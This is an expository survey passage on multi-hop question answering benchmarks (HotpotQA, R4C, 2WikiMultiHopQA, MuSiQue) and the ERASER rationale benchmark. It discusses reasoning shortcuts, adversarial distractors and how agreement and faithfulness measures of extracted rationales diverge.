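To measure human performance, Yang and colleagues had at least three new workers answer each of 1,000 questions, then compared the original worker's response with the new response that matched it best. The original workers had an answer F1 of 91.40 and a joint F1 of 82.55, but matched both the answer and the supporting facts exactly on only 52.30 per cent of questions. Workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing supporting facts may be the more subjective task.

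A high joint score requires a good answer and good evidence on the same question, but the model need not have used the evidence to get the answer.

### Training with and without supporting facts

Most HotpotQA models learn from the supporting facts. The original model reads all ten paragraphs and uses two components, which share much of the network, to predict the answer and whether the worker marked each sentence. The answer can depend on sentences the model did not select, so this is not a select-then-predict model, and its supporting facts are not guaranteed to be faithful. Learning to predict the supporting facts raised the answer F1 only from 56.19 to 58.28. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only the marked sentences, F1 reached 66.98, so the sentences are useful even if training on them adds little.

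Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Hop, Union, Generate*, describe a model called HUG that learns to select sentences without ever seeing which ones people marked. It chooses a pair of paragraphs d, then a set of sentences z within each, and finally writes the answer y from the question x and the chosen sentences. The probability of the whole sequence is

p(d, z, y | x) = p(d | x) × Π p(z_i | d_i, x) × p(y | z, x)

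where the product covers the sentence sets from the chosen paragraphs. Training raises the total probability of the correct answer over the most promising selections. Suppose there are only two candidate rationales, which HUG selects with probability 0.6 and 0.4. If the correct answer has probability 0.2 given the first and 0.9 given the second, its total probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. Selecting the second rationale more often would raise this total, so training pushes HUG in that direction. As with the beer reviews, the reward is for text from which the model can recover the answer.

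The results below are F1 scores on HotpotQA in the distractor setting. RAG retrieves text and generates an answer from it. Zhao and colleagues adapted RAG to select three sentences. SAE is a model trained on supporting facts.

| Model | Learns from supporting facts? | Sentences | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, small | no | 49.0 | 62.8 |
| HUG, small | no | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| HUG, large | no | 72.5 | 73.5 |
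| SAE | yes | 87.4 | 80.8 |

SAE is 7 points ahead of the large version of HUG on answers and 15 points ahead on sentences. One explanation is that HUG is worse at finding evidence. Another is that answering the questions does not require all the sentences that people marked, so HUG can leave some out and still answer correctly.

### How much one paragraph can do

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that cannot combine information from two paragraphs, because it runs BERT on the question and one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it outputs an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer is the one from the paragraph with the lowest score.

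This single-paragraph model had an answer F1 of 67.08 in the distractor setting. The original HotpotQA model, which could process the ten paragraphs together, had 58.28, and the best system that Min and colleagues list from the March 2019 leaderboard had 69.76 on the test set. A model could therefore come close to the best scores of the time without connecting paragraphs. This doesn't show that connecting them is useless, because the single-paragraph model used BERT, which is stronger than the original network.

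People can also answer many bridge questions with only one of the two original paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these questions, each with the original paragraph that contained the answer and eight distractors. Their F1 was 82.06, compared with 87.37 for other students who had all ten paragraphs.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions and sorted them by what made a single paragraph enough:

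| Type | Share | Example | Why one paragraph is or isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor | The distractors mention other universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position |
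| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding | The company had only one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
| Not compositional | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | One sentence contains everything |

The other 4 per cent had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Altogether, 69 of the 100 questions did not need both paragraphs. Weak distractors account for about half of these, and workers could not have prevented this because they never saw the distractors. But the redundant and non-compositional questions, 34 per cent of the sample, need only one paragraph whatever the distractors are. This is much higher than the 6 per cent that Yang and colleagues found. Comparison questions, which only Yang and colleagues' sample included, make up too small a share to explain the gap. Presumably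 Min and colleagues were stricter about what counts as necessary.

Comparison questions need both paragraphs more often. Min and colleagues sorted them automatically and found that 17 per cent clearly needed only one paragraph. The single-paragraph model had an F1 of 70.54 on those. It scored 54.46 on the questions that certainly needed both paragraphs and 56.16 on those that possibly did, which is close to chance for questions that mostly have two possible answers.

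The single-paragraph model can often find the answer from a small part of the question. When Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting from its question word, the model's F1 fell only to 52.13. For instance, "What government position was held" is enough to identify the answer if the paragraphs mention only one such position.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, set an even tighter limit by having two models score each sentence separately. The models had to pick a sentence that contained the answer. The simpler one succeeded for 45.4 per cent of HotpotQA questions and the better one for 57.2 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for random picks. One question, for example, asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. One sentence describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head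 office in Delhi, and the words it shares with the question are enough to find it. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their test is somewhat generous, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model does not have to choose between them.

### Adversarial documents

These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but an ordinary model that reads all the paragraphs might not use them. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) tested whether such a model uses them by adding documents that make the shortcut lead to a wrong answer as well as the right one.

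One of their examples asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, in 1992. The first paragraph identifies the father as Peter Schmeichel, and the second says he was voted the World's Best Goalkeeper. A model can skip the first step and look for any sentence about an IFFHS vote in 1992.

A program builds an adversarial document by copying the paragraph that contains the answer and making two changes. It replaces part of the answer with a similar word, so that "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". It also replaces the bridge entity, usually the title of an article, with a random title. The document now describes someone else winning a similar award. A model that searches only for the vote finds two answers, while one that first identifies Peter Schmeichel finds one. The program also adds documents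 in which the random titles occur naturally, so that a model can't detect the fakes by their unfamiliar titles. The new documents all replace distractors, so the total stays at ten. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the fake answer was also correct.

They tested the original HotpotQA model and their own version, which reads the question in two steps, each with and without training on supporting facts. The scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly, with four adversarial documents for each paragraph that contains the answer. The models in the last column also trained on adversarial documents.

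| Model | Ordinary test | Adversarial test | Adversarial test after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Original, with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

The original model lost nearly 16 points when tested with adversarial documents. In 96.3 per cent of the cases where these documents turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from one of them, as one would expect if the model had been matching words. Some of the drop may not be due to shortcuts, since near-copies of the right paragraph might also confuse a model that does connect the two paragraphs. But Jiang and Bansal also found shortcuts in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they read, so the models could often have used one.

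Training on supporting facts reduced the original model's loss to 9 points. This is decent evidence that learning to predict marked sentences can change how a model finds its answers, not just what it displays. But the two-step model did slightly worse on the adversarial test with this training than without it. Supporting facts helped both models only after adversarial training.

Min and colleagues also tested harder distractors, using real Wikipedia paragraphs that their single-paragraph model had wrongly selected as the source of the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after they retrained it with similar distractors, although it still could not connect information across paragraphs. The model could also still answer many questions when there were far more distractors. Its F1 was 53.12 when both original paragraphs were among 500 others.

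### Finding the evidence without connecting it

The supporting-fact score also has this problem. A model has to find sentences in both paragraphs to do well, but Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* that it can find the sentences in each paragraph separately.

Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War began. A sentence in one paragraph states that the Cold War began in 1947, and a sentence in another states that India became independent in 1947. A model that connects them uses the date in one to find the other. But if only one sentence mentions the start of the Cold War and only one mentions a country's independence with a date, a model can select both without comparing the dates. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning.

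Their test runs a model on each question twice, each time with one of the two supporting paragraphs removed. It keeps the more confident of the two answers and combines the sentences selected in both runs. Since the model never has both paragraphs at once, it cannot connect them, so disconnected reasoning can achieve whatever score it gets.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an ordinary answer F1 of 71.9. Only 17.5 of those points could not be achieved by disconnected reasoning, about the same as for the much weaker original model. Most of the progress between the two was therefore on questions, or parts of questions, that don't require connecting paragraphs. The 17.5 points are best read as a minimum for how much of XLNet's score comes from connecting paragraphs, because it may connect them even when it could answer without doing so.

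The results for evidence cast more doubt on rationale scores. After training on the altered inputs, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.2 and the marked sentences with an F1 of up to 75.7. Its sentence score is higher than HUG's 72.5 and the original model's 66.66, although both of those models could process all the evidence together. XLNet had an advantage over HUG because it was trained on marked sentences, but so was the original model. An F1 in the seventies therefore does not show that a model used the connections between the sentences.

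### What the shortcuts do to rationale scores

Suppose a worker marked two sentences for a question, and two models answer it correctly from the second sentence alone. The first model shows only the sentence it used, so it gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The second has learned from supporting facts that workers usually mark a sentence in each paragraph, so it shows both sentences and gets an F1 of 1.0, even though its rationale is less faithful. A third model that used both sentences would also get 1.0, so F1 can't distinguish it from the second model.

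Min and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If every bridge question had two marked sentences, a model that answered them all correctly, took every available shortcut and showed exactly the sentences it used would have a sentence F1 of 0.67 on 69 per cent of questions and 1.0 on the rest, for an average of about 0.77. HUG scores 0.71 on bridge questions. Shortcuts could explain much of its shortfall, but HUG could just as well be selecting the wrong sentences on questions that need both. The gap between HUG and a model that imitates annotators therefore can't be read as a gap in interpretability.

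A comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows the ambiguity. They trained a version of HUG that scores paragraphs separately instead of in pairs. On bridge questions, its sentence F1 was 55.2, against 71.0 for the full model, but its answer F1 was only 4 points lower, at 71.6. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it often reaches its answers by wrong reasoning. It may instead have answered from one good paragraph and added a second that made no difference. In either case the selected text would be a poor guide to the reasoning, but in the second the answer would have decent support.

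Showing both sentences can still be better for a reader. In the *Kiss and Tell* question, a sentence about an actress's government position is enough for a model that has ruled out the other nine paragraphs, but a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell that she was in the film. Penalizing the rationale for low recall is fair here if it is meant to justify the answer, but not if it is meant to show what the model did. When the evidence is redundant, the penalty is hard to defend for either purpose. A sentence that names the founder of Kaiser Ventures answers the question, and a second sentence about shipbuilding adds little for the reader.

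These findings have had a limited effect on how people describe the dataset. *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on a method for question answering with language models, still describes all questions in the development set as hard multi-hop questions, and uses 500 of them.

### R4C: marking steps instead of sentences

Researchers have tried to repair both the annotations and the questions. In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) concentrated on the annotations and pointed out that a marked sentence can contain irrelevant facts. Sentence 1 in the Malfunkshun example contains the facts that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second matters for the answer.

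They therefore asked workers to write derivations, which are short lists of the facts needed to reach the answer. Each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as "Andrew Wood", "is a member of", "Mother Love Bone". Of the 256 workers who took a qualification test, 45 passed. The dataset has 4,588 HotpotQA questions with three derivations each. Other workers judged whether they could answer a question from its derivation alone, and the majority said they could for 95.2 per cent of the derivations they checked. Two experts judged that 48 of 50 facts followed from their source sentences.

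A program scores a system's derivation by pairing its steps with those of a human derivation in the way that gives the highest total similarity. It measures similarity by the number of character changes needed to turn one phrase into another. In one example in *R4C*, three predicted steps match steps in a five-step human derivation with similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The total is 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63 and recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38. The program does this for all three human derivations and keeps the best match.

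Comparing characters is a crude way to compare meanings, since "is in" and "is located in" mean the same thing but differ in most of their characters. When qualified workers wrote new derivations for 100 questions, their F1 was only 69.0 against one human derivation and 75.6 against all three. The second figure is roughly the highest score we can expect from a system.

Inoue and colleagues tested two simple programs on R4C, giving both the supporting facts. One extracts every relation it can find and scores 16.5. For each sentence, the other takes the article's title, the main verb and a phrase that follows the verb, and it scores 55.4. Inoue and colleagues see a large gap between these scores and human performance, but the second program reaches nearly three quarters of the human score while ignoring the question. A high score on R4C would therefore need careful interpretation too.

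Derivations solve the problem of irrelevant facts within sentences but not the problem of shortcuts, because a system can guess the answer from one paragraph and then write a perfect derivation that uses both paragraphs. Derivations may also contain words that are not in the text, so they are not extractive rationales, and one can't use them directly to score a model that selects sentences.

### 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue: better questions

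Two later datasets were designed so that their questions leave no shortcut. 2WikiMultiHopQA, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), has 192,606 questions and combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a database of facts about the same subjects. Some of its questions leave out an intermediate step that has to be inferred from a logical rule. For example, a person's paternal grandfather is their father's father, so a question can ask about the grandfather without mentioning the father. *ConRAG* (2026), a method for answering such questions, counts 28 of these rules.

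2WikiMultiHopQA marks supporting sentences, as HotpotQA does, and also lists the evidence as database facts. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) notes that the sentences can lie in two to four of the ten paragraphs, while in HotpotQA they always lie in two. Its creators conclude from their experiments that the dataset ensures multi-hop reasoning. But they chose distractors by shared words, the same method that produced the weak distractors Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA.

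Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, also argue that 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are easy for large language models because they are built from a limited set of handwritten rules. For their own dataset, they joined existing questions that each need one paragraph into longer ones. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

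Shortcuts help a model more when a question has more steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get all the steps of a three-step question right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If it can guess the last step without the others 80 per cent of the time, it does better by skipping them. Trivedi and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs before joining them. They blanked out the first question's answer in the second question, which in this example leaves "Who succeeded ___?", and gave that question to a strong model with a set of paragraphs. If the model still found the answer, they discarded the pair. They also discarded questions that a model could answer without any paragraphs.

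The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including hard distractors. A second version pairs each question with a copy that cannot be answered because the necessary paragraphs are missing. A model that guesses from partial evidence will wrongly answer the copy too.

Trivedi and colleagues report that a single-hop model's F1 is 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. That alone doesn't prove the shortcuts are gone, because MuSiQue is harder overall. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, SAE, which learns from marked evidence and can use several paragraphs, drops by nearly as much, from an answer F1 of 80.8 on HotpotQA to 52.3 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's substantially lower score on the test for disconnected reasoning is better evidence, because that test measures the shortcuts directly. MuSiQue is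 clearly an improvement, although its filter can only catch shortcuts that the models of 2021 could find.

For rationale scoring, the benefit is that a model which answers a MuSiQue question from the text will usually have needed every supporting paragraph. Showing what it used and matching the annotation then come to much the same thing. But MuSiQue marks only paragraphs, not sentences, so it is a blunter standard for extractive rationales than HotpotQA. It is also much harder for models that learn without marked evidence. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 44.4 for HUG's selections, against 75.2 for SAE. (They label these scores as sentence F1, and it is unclear which sentences they counted as correct.)

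### Answering from memory

All these tests concern which paragraphs a model needs, but a language model may need none of them. HotpotQA's questions come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and language models are usually trained on Wikipedia. A model that has learned who succeeded Sam Nujoma can answer the Namibia question without the paragraphs, even though that question passed the filter for MuSiQue.

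In 2019, Chen and Durrett showed another way a model can do well without the text. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with the correct answer and nine wrong options drawn at random from the names and other entities in the paragraphs. A small network given only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.01 per cent of the time. Two models that were also given the paragraphs reached 70.01 and 68.75 per cent. The small network probably hadn't memorised the answers. It could learn that a question about a city needs a city as its answer, and often only one of the ten options is a city. This shortcut is far less useful when a model has to produce the answer, but memorised facts help in either format.

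The scoring problem is worse when a model can answer from memory. If it doesn't use the text, a faithful rationale would be empty and have a recall of 0, but the model could score 1.0 by displaying two sentences on the right subject. This can happen even in a select-then-predict model, because a predictor restricted to the selected text can still use what it learned in training. HUG, for example, writes its answers with BART, a pre-trained language model that receives the question along with the selected sentences, so it could sometimes answer correctly even when those sentences are useless.

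Questions that can be answered without the text also weaken the training signal for models that learn to select evidence without marked sentences, because every selection then looks equally good. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this on MultiRC, a reading test where common sense is often enough to pick the right option. When they replaced HUG's answer-writing component with a classifier, the F1 of the sentences HUG selected fell from 48.4 to 20.0.

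One can check whether a model is answering from memory by asking it the same questions without any paragraphs. If it answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without the paragraphs and 80 with them, agreement with the supporting facts on the first 40 is very weak evidence about how it found the answers. The 40 it answers correctly only with the paragraphs are a better test, provided that they need both paragraphs.

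## ERASER: seven datasets under one set of measures

HotpotQA, the beer reviews and the film reviews each have their own annotation rules and scores, so it is hard to tell whether a method that does well on one would do well on another. DeYoung and colleagues created ERASER to make such comparisons possible. They put seven existing datasets into one format, collected extra annotations for three and proposed the same measures for all. They were inspired by GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that they credit with driving rapid progress by giving researchers a common target.

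HotpotQA is not among the seven. ERASER's tasks are all classification, whereas most HotpotQA answers are phrases from the text. The closest equivalent is MultiRC, whose questions depend on several sentences of a passage. These questions can have more than one correct answer, so DeYoung and colleagues paired each question with each of its candidate answers and labelled each pair true or false.

### The seven datasets

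The marked shares below are for the validation data with the original annotations.

| Dataset | Task | Unit marked | Average length (tokens) | Share marked | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a medical trial find that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome? | sentences | 4,761 | 1.4% | for a subset |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article | passage | 3,583 | 7.1% | for a subset |
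| Film reviews | Positive or negative? | phrases | 774 | 7.5% | in the test set |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | sentences | 327 | 21.6% | more or less |
| MultiRC | Is a candidate answer correct? | sentences | 303 | 18.5% | more or less |
| CoS-E | Common-sense question with five options | words and phrases | 28 | 27.1% | more or less |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or do neither? | words | 16 | 25.6% | more or less |

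The annotators of each dataset worked under different rules. In e-SNLI, for instance, they had to mark words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if the pair was neutral. Nobody can tell that a pair is neutral without comparing the two sentences, so a model that marks words in both loses precision for including evidence it needed.

DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations where the originals were incomplete, as they did for the film reviews. Four medical professionals marked 125 of the trial articles in Evidence Inference, which took about half an hour each. This raised the marked share in the validation data from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. For BoolQ, three Mechanical Turk workers marked each of 199 articles. The work took 21 minutes on average and paid $1.50, a low rate that DeYoung and colleagues say they did not intend.

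### What changed on the way into the collection

FEVER originally had a third class, for claims that the sources neither support nor refute. DeYoung and colleagues dropped it, presumably because such claims have no evidence to mark. They also dropped claims with support in more than one document. ERASER's version of FEVER therefore can't test whether a model would correctly present no evidence when there is none, or whether it can combine documents as HotpotQA was meant to require.

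BoolQ needed the most reconstruction. Its creators had kept the short passages that answer the questions but not the Wikipedia articles around them. DeYoung and colleagues downloaded a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and used a program to find the text most similar to each passage. They discarded questions whose best match scored below 90 out of 100. Models originally answered each question from its passage, but in ERASER they also have to find that passage in an article of about 3,600 tokens.

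The changes to the other datasets were smaller. CoS-E came with highlighted words and written explanations, but ERASER keeps only the highlights. DeYoung and colleagues removed CoS-E questions that had no highlights or whose highlights they could not find in the text, and they removed Evidence Inference items for the same reason. They also kept source documents from appearing in both the training and the test data, except in BoolQ, whose training and validation questions can be about the same article.

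### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Alongside the agreement measures, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label when it reads the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where every probability is for the label that the model originally predicted. Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 65 per cent when the rationale is removed and to 90 per cent when it reads only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

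High scores are better for comprehensiveness and low scores are better for sufficiency, which is easy to misread. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the rationale, which would be strange if the rationale were the reason for its prediction. Negative sufficiency means the rest of the text had been making the model less confident.

A rationale can also do well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness if it contains enough evidence for the prediction but not all of it. If a review praises the acting in two places and the rationale includes only one, that passage may be enough for a confident prediction, so sufficiency is close to 0. Removing it leaves the other passage in place, so comprehensiveness is also close to 0.

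Importance scores must be turned into selections before these formulas can be applied. One option is to keep as many of the top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset. For their published results, DeYoung and colleagues instead compute the change in confidence at several cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and average the results. Suppose removing these shares of the review lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.94, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40. The falls are 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, which add up to 1.06. The published formula divides this total by six because it also includes the starting point, where nothing has been removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.18.

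Percentages make long and short texts more comparable, but not fully. In a film review of average length, the top 1 per cent is about 8 tokens and the top 50 per cent is about 387. In an e-SNLI pair of 16 tokens, even the top 5 per cent is less than one token. The possible range of such an average also depends on the model, so comparisons between models can mislead, as *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy examples.

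### Agreement and faithfulness give different rankings

To get baseline results for importance scores, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and scored the words by attention, gradients and LIME. The classifier was a recurrent network on top of BERT for most datasets. For Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose documents were too long for BERT, they used simpler word representations instead. They also assigned random scores, averaged over ten runs, for comparison.

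| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Compreh.: attention | Compreh.: LIME | Compreh.: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
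| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention scores higher than LIME on agreement (0.417 against 0.280) but lower on comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187). Gradients fall between them on both (0.385 and 0.142), so the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. Sufficiency is nearly the same for attention (0.097) and LIME (0.093). LIME has higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, while attention has higher agreement on five. A researcher who chose between the two by agreement alone would therefore usually choose the method whose top-ranked words matter less to the prediction.

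DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention does badly on faithfulness because, by the time the classifier computes it, the numbers that represent each word already contain information from the words around it. A high weight on "superb" may reflect the whole sentence, and deleting that word then changes little. LIME's lead on comprehensiveness is not very surprising, because LIME scores words by removing them and observing the output, which is nearly the same operation as the test.

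The most extreme case is Evidence Inference. Attention has an AUPRC of 0.506 there, about 36 times the random value, yet removing the words with the most attention makes no difference to the classifier's confidence. But the classifier is poor. Its F1, averaged over the classes, is only 0.429, and on BoolQ it is 0.471. Such a weak classifier isn't well suited to testing faithfulness, and DeYoung and colleagues note that the differences between methods tend to be marginal when the classifier is weak.

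### When random scores do as well

On CoS-E, random scores have an AUPRC of 0.594 and attention has 0.606. The random value is high partly because people marked a large share of the text and partly because the texts are short. If one word out of five is marked, a random order is equally likely to put it in any of the five positions, which give a precision of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. The average is 0.46, although only 20 per cent of the text is marked.

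That effect explains the random value on e-SNLI but not the one on CoS-E. With 7 or 8 marked tokens out of 28, random scores should give about 0.35. A value of 0.59 would fit a 14-token text with half its tokens marked, so perhaps the scoring covered the question but not its five answer options.

Attention scores 0.606 on CoS-E and 0.417 on film reviews, but the CoS-E score covers only 3 per cent of the distance between the random value and a perfect score, compared with 21 per cent on film reviews. Its comprehensiveness on CoS-E is also barely above random. The classifier has learned something about the task, since it picks the right option 48.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent, but its attention weights don't indicate which words it relies on.

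FEVER is a cleaner case because the classifier's task score is 0.870. Random scores agree with the human annotations slightly better than attention does (0.244 against 0.235) and do almost as well on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the words with the most attention lowers the classifier's confidence as much as keeping random words does (sufficiency is 0.122 for both). All three measures therefore indicate that attention is uninformative here.

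LIME's results on FEVER point to a problem with the agreement measure instead. LIME finds words that matter to the classifier, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212, but its AUPRC is only 0.291. The annotators marked whole sentences, so a method gets a high AUPRC only if it ranks every word of those sentences, including "the" and "of", above the rest of the text. Suppose 60 of 300 words are marked, and the classifier used only five of them. A method that ranked those five first and everything else at random would have an AUPRC of only about 0.31, compared with 0.21 for a fully random order.

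### Models that select first

DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that select text before predicting. They trained the model of Lei and colleagues with and without human rationales, and compared it with a pipeline of two separate BERT networks. The first network learns from human rationales to pick out evidence, and the second predicts the label from that evidence. Each cell below gives the task score followed by the token F1.

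| Dataset | Lei model, without human rationales | Lei model, with human rationales | BERT pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
| Film reviews | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
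| CoS-E | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.331 | 0.344 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.701 |

When trained without human rationales, the Lei model has a token F1 of 0.000 on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to a breakdown in training caused by REINFORCE, the sampling method with noisy gradients. A random selection would sometimes overlap with the marked text, so a score of zero suggests that the generator selected nothing, or almost nothing.

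The model still has a task score of 0.648 on MultiRC, compared with 0.655 for the classifier that reads the entire passage, so access to the passage seems to have added almost nothing. The input also includes the question and the candidate answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that common sense is often enough to pick the right option. If the predictor used only the question and the answer, an empty rationale is accurate, because the predictor used none of the passage.

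Training on human rationales raises the token F1 on MultiRC from 0.000 to 0.456 but the task score by only 0.007. The model trained this way looks far more interpretable because it displays sentences that people consider relevant, but those sentences may contribute very little to its predictions. DeYoung and colleagues observe more generally that agreement with human rationales doesn't seem strongly correlated with how well these models predict.

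On film reviews, the model trained on human rationales has the lower token F1, probably because it learned from the sparser original annotations. But its IoU F1 rises from 0.012 to 0.124, which suggests that it learned to select phrases closer in length to those humans mark.

No model design does well on all seven datasets. The BERT pipeline does very well on FEVER, where the evidence consists of whole sentences, but poorly on film reviews, where people marked phrases and the pipeline can select only sentences. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that researchers need models that can adapt the length of their rationales to the task.

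### The caveats that came with it

DeYoung and colleagues called their public ranking a "results board" because they didn't privilege any one measure, and they described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question. They also published the test sets, partly because they didn't consider the choice of measures settled, and planned to collect hidden test annotations later. Public test data lets researchers examine individual errors, but it also lets them pick the settings that happen to work best on the test.

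DeYoung and colleagues are less careful in the announcement on the website of Salesforce, where three of them worked. They write that many models are close to human performance on these datasets but lag far behind in explaining their predictions. The baseline results don't establish this. Several of the classifiers perform far below humans, and low agreement can mean that a model used different evidence from the annotators, not that its explanation was bad.

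### How researchers use ERASER now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 tend to use one or two of the datasets, or only the measures. The film reviews remain popular because of their exhaustive test annotations. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) gives the simplicity of the task as another reason to use them, since a mismatch with the annotators can't then be due to a failure to understand the review. This makes the scores easier to interpret, although a model that understands a review can still base its prediction on a sentence the annotators didn't mark.

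*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* describes the film reviews as the only suitable dataset for its method, which selects longer stretches of text. It replaces ERASER's five cut-offs with nineteen, from 5 to 95 per cent of the words. LIME's comprehensiveness on film reviews is 0.496 with these cut-offs, compared with 0.187 in the original results. The classifiers also differ, but much of the increase probably comes from the new cut-offs, since removing most of a review is bound to lower the classifier's confidence.

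Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten language models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, to classify the film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own prediction would change, and measured what share of the edits fell inside the human rationales. This share rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78.

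Other researchers apply ERASER's measures to data outside the benchmark. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports IoU F1, token F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on HateXplain, a set of social media posts. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compute sufficiency for human rationales instead of a model's. They interpret it as a measure of how much the unmarked context affects the prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier is more confident when given only the marked words than when given the full sentence.

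The names of the two faithfulness measures have spread further than their definitions:

| Work | What it measures | Good sufficiency | Good comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Fall in the probability of the predicted label | low | high |
| *Agentic LLM reasoning* | One minus the size of the change for sufficiency; features masked one at a time for comprehensiveness | high | high |
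| *Varied Explanations* | Whether the predicted label stays the same or changes | high | high |
| *Sentence-Level Attribution* | How well a language model can still generate the same content | high | low |

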